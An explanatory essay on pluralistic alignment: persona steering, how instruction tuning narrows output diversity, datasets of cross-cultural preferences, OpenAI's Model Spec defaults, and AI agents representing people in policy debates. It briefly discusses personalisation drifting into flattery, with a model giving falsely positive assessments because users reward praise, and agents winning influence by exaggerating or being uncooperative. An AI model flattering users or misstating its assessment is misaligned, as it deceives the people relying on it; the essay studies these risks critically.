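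Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* that choosing the model that responded more strongly to personas could worsen the fit to real survey answers. Adjusting the temperature removed most of this loss of fit, but there were still errors in how the groups ranked.

They also measured how 57 attributes changed the answers of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. In some models, patterns in these changes predicted the effects on new questions. But using one model's pattern to predict another's did worse than a single adjustment for overall strength in 40 of 42 cases. Rewording the prompt could also make an earlier pattern less useful. A developer who has checked that a persona works should check again after changing the model or the wording.

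### How post-training narrows the choice

Examples from a user can provide more information than a description, but post-training can make a model worse at using them. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on tasks such as predicting a person's next survey answer from their earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. On ability tests where each question had one right answer, it raised accuracy more often than it lowered it.

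Gemma's main problem on one of these surveys was overconfidence. Its accuracy at predicting individuals' answers fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, so the probability it typically gave to the person's real answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. Llama's loss on the same task rose only from 1.57 to 1.76, so the damage depends on how developers carry out post-training.

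Instruction-tuned models also matched the spread of human opinion less well than base models on every dataset tested. Fröhling and colleagues describe a similar result from Hu and others (2026), who found that instruction-tuned models did best on tasks where people mostly gave the same answer and base models did best where answers varied.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that part of the narrowing comes from maximising average reward. The standard learning rule illustrates how this can happen. If $z_i$ is the network's raw score for answer $i$, $p_i$ the answer's probability and $r_i$ its reward, each step changes $z_i$ in proportion to

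$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0, so the average is 0.8. The changes are 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. The first answer pulls ahead of the second although they are equally good, simply because it was already more common. The paper's remedy is to scale rewards by the inverse of probability, which removes this advantage.

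Spectrum Tuning trains a base model on sequences that each contain a description of a source, such as one person's survey record, followed by many outputs from that source in random order. The model learns to predict each output, so it has to spread its probability widely at first and narrow it as examples accumulate. The data come from more than 40 collections, and Sorensen and colleagues kept separate collections for testing.

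The new models matched human and other target distributions better than the base models in 10 of 21 tests, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. They also gave more varied answers. When Sorensen and colleagues asked for 100 outputs on tasks with many valid answers, the Gemma version produced about 40 different valid ones, compared with about 6 for the instruction-tuned model. But the new models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on ordinary tests of ability, and they often failed to follow specific requests such as answering in five words.

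### Does a large enough model remove the choice between pooling and splitting?

The case for a large model is strong on capacity, because a big enough network with reliable labels can store every operator's policy exactly. It can also learn from the data which states operators agree on, whereas MA-BC needs a rule to separate those states from disputed ones. Developers can then train one model on all the operators' data without blending their policies.

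A larger network still can't reliably predict what a rare group wants without evidence. Many methods, in effect, start each person at the population average and move away from it as records accumulate. Suppose the population overtakes 90% of the time and this average counts as much as 20 of a person's own records. After a cautious driver has stayed behind five lorries, the model still predicts a 72% chance that the driver will overtake. After 180 such records, the prediction falls to 9%. A model trained on many similar drivers can adjust faster because it can identify the type, but this doesn't help with the first few members of a rare group.

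Training for one purpose can also damage another, even when the network has room for both. A training step that reduces the error on the fast driver's records changes shared weights, which increases the error on the cautious driver's records if the two gradients conflict. If the fast driver supplies most of the data, most steps will favour that driver. Sorensen and colleagues found that training a model to be a good assistant made it worse at adapting to individuals, which looks like an example of this interference. They suggest that developers may need to specialise models for one purpose or the other.

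A larger network can even be more prone to ignoring information about the user. In another of Kim and Kim's tests, simulated users disagreed only about cats and dogs. VPL correctly predicted 99.7% of choices with a 3-billion-parameter model but only 75.3% with an 8-billion-parameter model, whose user code collapsed. Kim and Kim's method reached 100% with both models, so better training can solve this problem.

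Finally, the system may follow the wrong person's preferences. Models stronger than those in these persona tests will probably use descriptions better, but if two retired drivers have identical descriptions, a model can't use them to predict which driver wants to overtake.

The lorry example shows roughly how certain a car should be before it personalises. Suppose each passenger values their preferred action at 0.9, waiting for the passing lane at 0.6 and the opposite action at 0.1. If the car identifies the passenger's type correctly with probability $q$, personalising is worth $0.9q + 0.1(1-q)$ on average. This beats waiting only if $q$ is above 62.5%. If the opposite action were worth −1, because it terrified the passenger, the car would need to be at least 84% sure.

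## What does this imply for serving diverse groups of users?

When a car is behind the lorry and it is unclear which passenger it is carrying, its screen can show the options and let the passenger pick one, which avoids a guess or a compromise. A chatbot can similarly set out several answers instead of choosing between them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this Overton pluralism and defines two alternatives, steerable and distributional pluralism.

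### Three forms of pluralism

The Overton window is a political science term for the range of policies the public considers acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, which people can verify conclusively or which the overwhelming majority accepts, whatever their background.

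A steerably pluralistic model answers from a specified perspective, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose a user asks whether a town should lower its speed limit. Half of the residents think it should, 30% think it shouldn't, and 20% would lower it only near schools.

| Form | What the model does | Meaning of "faithful" | Main risk |
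|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all three positions | Shows the range of views and leaves the choice to the user | Makes weak positions look as strong as good ones |
| Steerable | Answers from the perspective the user specifies | Reproduces each operator on request | Stereotypes the people behind a label |
| Distributional | Supports a lower limit in half of its answers | Reproduces the mix in the population | Repeats harmful views as often as people hold them |

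None of these forms produces an agreed aggregate or rules out dominated behaviour. A distributionally pluralistic adviser gives each user one opinion drawn at random, so it has the same weakness as the car that tosses a coin behind the lorry. Drawing at random is useful for simulating a survey, which is one of the applications Sorensen and colleagues have in mind, but it is a poor way to advise someone. Overton pluralism suits advice better, though it requires a setting that allows a long answer and doesn't help when the system has to act.

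### How researchers test each form

Anyone who claims that a model is pluralistic also has to specify whose judgements count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work up to October 2026, separates a model's objective from its human reference, the group whose judgements count. That group may be a whole population, a country or a subgroup, and each objective needs its own test.

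For Overton pluralism, they pair two measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{supported views presented}}{\text{all supported views}}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{\text{supported views presented}}{\text{all views presented}}$$

If residents hold four positions and the model lists three of them plus two that no resident holds, its coverage is 75% (three of four) and its validity is 60% (three of five). Measuring coverage alone would reward a model for listing as many positions as possible, whether or not residents hold them.

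Anyone steering a model toward a group's views needs evidence that its answers moved closer to those views, because persona prompts can exaggerate them. If 60% of retirees support a lower limit, and describing a retiree in the prompt raises the share of the model's answers that support it from 50% to 90%, the model's error grows from 10 percentage points to 30.

For distributional pluralism, a common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's share in the model's output and its share in the population. If people choose three answers in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model gives them in the proportions 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1. Yet the model never gives the answer that 10% of people choose, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking for missing answers separately.

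They also recommend checking a model's results for each group as well as its overall result because, as with personas, a model can get the total right while assigning views to the wrong people.

Of the 70 works in the survey, 29 specify both a form of pluralism and an identifiable set of real people to test it against. Some test more than one such combination, for a total of 38. Only four of the 38 concern Overton pluralism, while 16 concern steerable pluralism and 18 distributional pluralism. None tests whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup, although a chatbot that gives advice in many countries would need to cover that range in each one.

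### What carries over from demonstrations

As in the driving examples, developers of conversational models should record who made each judgement, share data where people agree and keep it separate where they don't. They should also make sure that the data contain the options people want, because comparisons can leave out a good option just as the demonstrations left out the passing lane. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular candidate replies, no number of comparisons will reveal this difference.

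The guarantees for separate training and MA-BC are harder to apply to a chatbot, because they cover only the experts who supplied the data, and most of a chatbot's users supplied none. For example, Zhang and colleagues hired annotators through a data-labelling platform, and people who take such work may not share the preferences of other people of the same age and nationality.

Matching users to annotators by background leaves much of this gap open. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten language models with 50,116 people in 30 countries on survey questions about values, scoring how closely each person's answers matched each model's. Country and 15 social traits, including education, income and religion, together explained only 28% to 43% of the variation in these scores. Some of the rest is probably noise in people's answers, but a developer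 who knows all 16 facts about a user still knows fairly little about how well a model fits that user.

People within a group also disagree, whereas MA-BC assumes that each expert always takes the same action in a given state. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses. On toxicity, agreement within each gender, political and ethnic group they compared was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Training one policy per group would therefore repeat the original problem on a smaller scale, because each policy would still pool data from people who disagree.

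Two drivers can stop at the same red light, but two users rarely write the same message, so conversation also has no short list of shared states. Zhang and colleagues got at least ten people to judge each of 2,582 prompts only because they chose some of the prompts in advance. With ordinary conversations, a developer has to decide which messages are similar enough to pool. Two parents who ask how to talk to a teenager about alcohol may use nearly the same words but need different answers, because one family drinks wine at dinner and the other doesn't drink for religious reasons.

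We don't know whether people's judgements of chatbots lie on a Pareto front, or even which objectives would define one. Ali and colleagues asked participants about five qualities, and participants rated 20.8% of the responses they considered emotionally aware as toxic too. Someone who picks such a response may have weighed the two qualities carefully or may have missed the toxicity, so a model that copies the choice could be reproducing an oversight.

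### What it costs to include a small group

In the earlier driving example with 20 disputed states, the simple rule from Sheebaelhamd and colleagues required about 2,900 samples from each expert for those states alone. Data from other people can't replace them. If a group supplies 1% of the data and needs 2,900 samples of its own, the whole dataset must contain about

$$\frac{2{,}900}{0.01} = 290{,}000$$

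samples. Random variation would leave the group short about half the time at that size, and raising the chance of success to 95% takes about 299,000. A group that supplies 0.1% of the data would need 2.9 million.

These numbers come from a worst-case bound for a small driving problem, and a language model that generalises well could need far fewer samples. But however many samples a group needs, the total required is still that number divided by the group's share of the data. Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released, has 233,319 comparisons, so a group that supplied 1% of them would have about 2,300. These would come from roughly 36 people, and repeated answers from one person are a weak substitute for answers from many.

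Targeted sampling requires far fewer samples. Suppose one group makes up 1% of the population and nine others make up 11% each. Recruiting until every group has 2,900 samples takes 29,000 in total, a tenth of what random sampling needs. If the developer then pools all the records into one reward model with equal weight, the small group has 10% of the influence instead of 1%. If the aim is to estimate what the whole population thinks, the developer can correct this by weighting each record by its group's true share. The developer can't use sampling to decide whether a small group should have extra influence on a shared policy, because that is a question about welfare.

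Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether a model has served a group well. In a survey of 1,500 people, a group that makes up 1% of respondents has 15 members, and the margin of error for that group on a yes-or-no question is about 25 percentage points. In a survey of 15,000 people, it is still 8 points.

Wu and Bodhwani suggest stabilising such estimates with partial pooling, which borrows information from larger groups, provided that researchers state their assumptions. Wightman and colleagues offer some support for this, as they found that models that allowed social traits to interact predicted people's scores little better than models that added up each trait's effect. A developer might therefore estimate the views of young rural Catholics partly from data on young people, rural people and Catholics. But the scores average over dozens of questions, so the approach could still fail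 on a particular question.

### Whom the multinational datasets sampled

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was an early attempt to record whose preferences a dataset contains. It covers 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 English-speaking people, and links each rating to a detailed, pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it. The participants came from 75 countries, but Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues note in *PLURAL* (2026) that over 65% were white and over 40% came from the United States or Britain.

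Community Alignment followed in 2025, with 3,603 annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and 2,215 of the annotators form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

Zhang and colleagues separately surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample in each of the same five countries. Participants chose between responses written to reflect different values, such as tradition versus secular reasoning, or economic security versus self-expression. Every country had substantial numbers of people on both sides of each divide. Nearly all of the 21 language models they tested leaned towards secular and self-expressive values when answering in English, and this matched only 41% of people's preferences.

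In the European survey, Wightman and colleagues found that models' answers were closer to those of richer, more educated and less religious people. The largest gap was between countries, with Sweden closest to the models and Bulgaria furthest away. Giving every country the same social mix in the analysis hardly changed these differences, so they aren't simply due to some countries having more graduates or higher incomes.

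Ali and colleagues found differences between groups in a narrower task, where everyone rated responses from the same set of prompts about gender. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Age groups differed mainly on helpfulness, which people in their fifties rated lower than young adults did.

### What changed when models trained on the data

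Training on comparisons between candidate responses can't teach a model a difference in values that the candidates don't contain. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a single model to write four responses with diverse values at once raised the figure to 60%. Fine-tuning on comparisons between these more diverse responses made models favour whichever value the researchers chose, with win rates of around 70% to 90% over the original model. When the candidates were drawn in the usual way, the win rates stayed close to chance.

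These experiments used prompts from PRISM, and a language model chose the preferred responses and graded the results. They show that more varied candidate responses make differences in values learnable, but not that training on Community Alignment's human judgements gives people better answers.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the Community Alignment dataset against their own, PLURAL, which contains about 500,000 synthetic comparisons. They started with survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries. For each person, a language model wrote realistic questions, each with one response that fitted the person's answers and one that didn't. They then trained separate models for five countries and compared the models with scores from GLOBE, an older study of national cultures. Training on PLURAL reduced the average error by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with the other three countries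 in between. Training on Community Alignment produced a moderate improvement for India but none for Brazil.

The researchers also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two responses was more typical of their country's values. The evaluators chose the PLURAL model over the original 66% of the time, although the advantage in Brazil was too small to be statistically reliable. The 66% probably overstates the difference in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts where the two models' scores differed most. Evaluators asked what is typical may also choose a stereotype, since someone in India might recognise a response as typically Indian and still not want it.

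The trained models differed much less than the countries did, preserving only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the preferred responses alone, preserved 30%, so the training method caused at least part of the loss.

In Ali and colleagues' experiments, the choice of raters mattered less than how the developer handled their disagreements. Models trained on ratings from liberal, white or female participants scored 3 to 5 percentage points better on toxicity or emotional awareness than models trained on ratings from conservative, Black or male participants. But keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing conflicting ratings with a majority vote did. This result is plausible because majority voting discards the ratings of the minority who noticed something offensive, but it concerns only toxicity, which most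 people want less of.

Better data may not be enough for smaller communities. *CommunityBench* (2026) tested 17 models and found that they had limited ability to model the preferences of particular communities.

### When should the answer depend on the user?

Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model tied to one set of values is less useful to people who don't share them, and favour customisation within limits. The disagreement is mostly about where to set those limits.

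Users' preferences shouldn't change the facts a system gives them. Two passengers may want different driving on an icy road, but the chance of skidding at a given speed is the same for both. The car can adapt how it drives and how much detail it gives, but it shouldn't give the bold passenger a lower estimate of the risk. Deciding which questions have a correct answer is harder. Developers can exclude reasonable views by treating too many questions as settled, or present errors as matters of opinion by treating too few that way.

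A harder conflict arises when widely held values clash with developers' safety rules. PLURAL includes the views of survey respondents who think men should have more right to a job than women, and its synthetic responses defend those views. Agarwal and colleagues found that training barely changed how closely models matched countries' views on gender equality, perhaps because existing safety training counteracted it. They leave open whether a closer match would be faithful representation or harmful bias.

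I think whether a model should follow a user's preferences depends heavily on who bears the consequences. If a user wants help planning a traditional wedding, the model can follow the user's values. If a manager wants advice on choosing between a male and a female applicant, the applicants have a stake in the answer, and neither chose the model's settings. The cyclist beside the bold passenger's car is in the same position. A defender of local norms could reply that most advice affects other people in some way, and that a developer in another country has no better claim to speak for the applicants. That is a good reason to reserve fixed rules for serious harms, but the manager's preference alone still isn't enough to decide what the model should advise.

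The user's culture can be a poor guide too. Someone who asks how to decline a family invitation may want to follow local custom, or may be asking because they don't want to. *Whose Norms?* (2026) had 200 people in five countries decide whether a response should follow the culture or allow the personal preference. A chatbot can often find out what the user wants by asking, which is safer than inferring it from their nationality.

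Flattery is a risk because personalisation learns from what users reward. If someone consistently prefers responses that praise their business plan, the comparisons can't show whether they want a warmer tone or a falsely positive assessment. A sensible policy would adjust its tone to the user but keep its assessment the same. Asking the person in advance whether they want to hear about serious flaws would probably give better evidence of what they want than their reaction to hearing about one.

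Privacy limits personalisation even when the preferences are harmless. A model must have information about someone's religion or health to adapt to it, and targeted sampling of a small group requires knowing who belongs to it. Removing names gives only partial protection, because ten yes-or-no facts that each divide a population in half can narrow 1,000 people down to about one. A preference stated for a single conversation exposes less than a permanent profile, but the user has to repeat it each time.

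Judging the result by average satisfaction can also hide poor performance for a small group. If a model predicts 99% of choices correctly for most users but 50% for a group that makes up 1% of users, its overall accuracy is still 98.5%. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation and pluralism as separate goals because predicting one user's preferences well doesn't show that a system represents a population's disagreements.

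### Fixed rules and defaults at OpenAI

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out which rules are fixed and what users can choose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which the company's instructions take priority over those from developers who build products on its models, and developers' instructions take priority over users'.

Hard rules apply whatever a developer or user wants. They mostly prohibit behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes or direct physical harm, break laws or undermine the chain of command. Everything else is a default that people can change. A model may adjust its tone or style to the context without being asked. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults, but only an explicit instruction can override them. For example, a user can ask for a one-sided argument, but the model shouldn't give one just because the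 user seems to hold that view. By default, models should also avoid flattery, and OpenAI says it doesn't intend to optimise responses for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

In one of the document's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI argues that if models obeyed only instructions they considered good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. That is a fair argument for having few hard rules. But OpenAI still makes moral judgements when it writes the rules and the defaults, and the defaults have the most influence on people who never change them.

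This arrangement is closest to steerable pluralism within fixed limits. It doesn't require the defaults to match the views of any population. OpenAI collects public input through feedback forms, published criticism and what it describes as efforts to gather democratic input, and it says this has led to many changes. Staff from across the company approve the final text, so the public's role is advisory. The document has no rule for weighing one group's comments against another's. The text also changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August that clarified how models should handle false premises and what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers.

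### Agents that speak for people

Few people have time to comment on a long policy document. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could take part in policy discussions on people's behalf. In their November 2026 study, 746 American participants tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities.

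- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four agents that played other people.
- With pluralistic agents, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy without a debate.

When participants compared the three processes directly, they gave direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. On these ratings, the agents closed only a little over half of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction, based on a questionnaire that participants completed after each process, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

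Participants generally thought their agents represented them accurately, though one felt theirs had been "steamrolled". Each discussion included only one real person, so the study doesn't show how agents would handle a conflict between real people with opposed interests. Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of representation, because someone may like a process that gives their views little weight.

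Anthis and colleagues measured influence separately, in 5,947 deliberations where simulated people replaced the participants. They compared the budget each simulated person wanted with the one the group adopted. If a person wants to divide the money among four priorities as 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives each priority 25, the two budgets are 80% similar.

Simulated people had more influence when they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences as numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than stating them plainly. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on Mistral Large. Telling an agent to be more analytical made no significant difference.

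Some of this inequality may be justified, since a person with detailed and firm views might reasonably want a more forceful agent. But a campaign could give thousands of supporters the same instructions for getting their way. Of the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a limited number of turns to use when it chooses, but haven't yet tested this. Equal word limits and a random speaking order would remove two of the advantages they found, but people whose agents ran on a more persuasive model would still have more influence.
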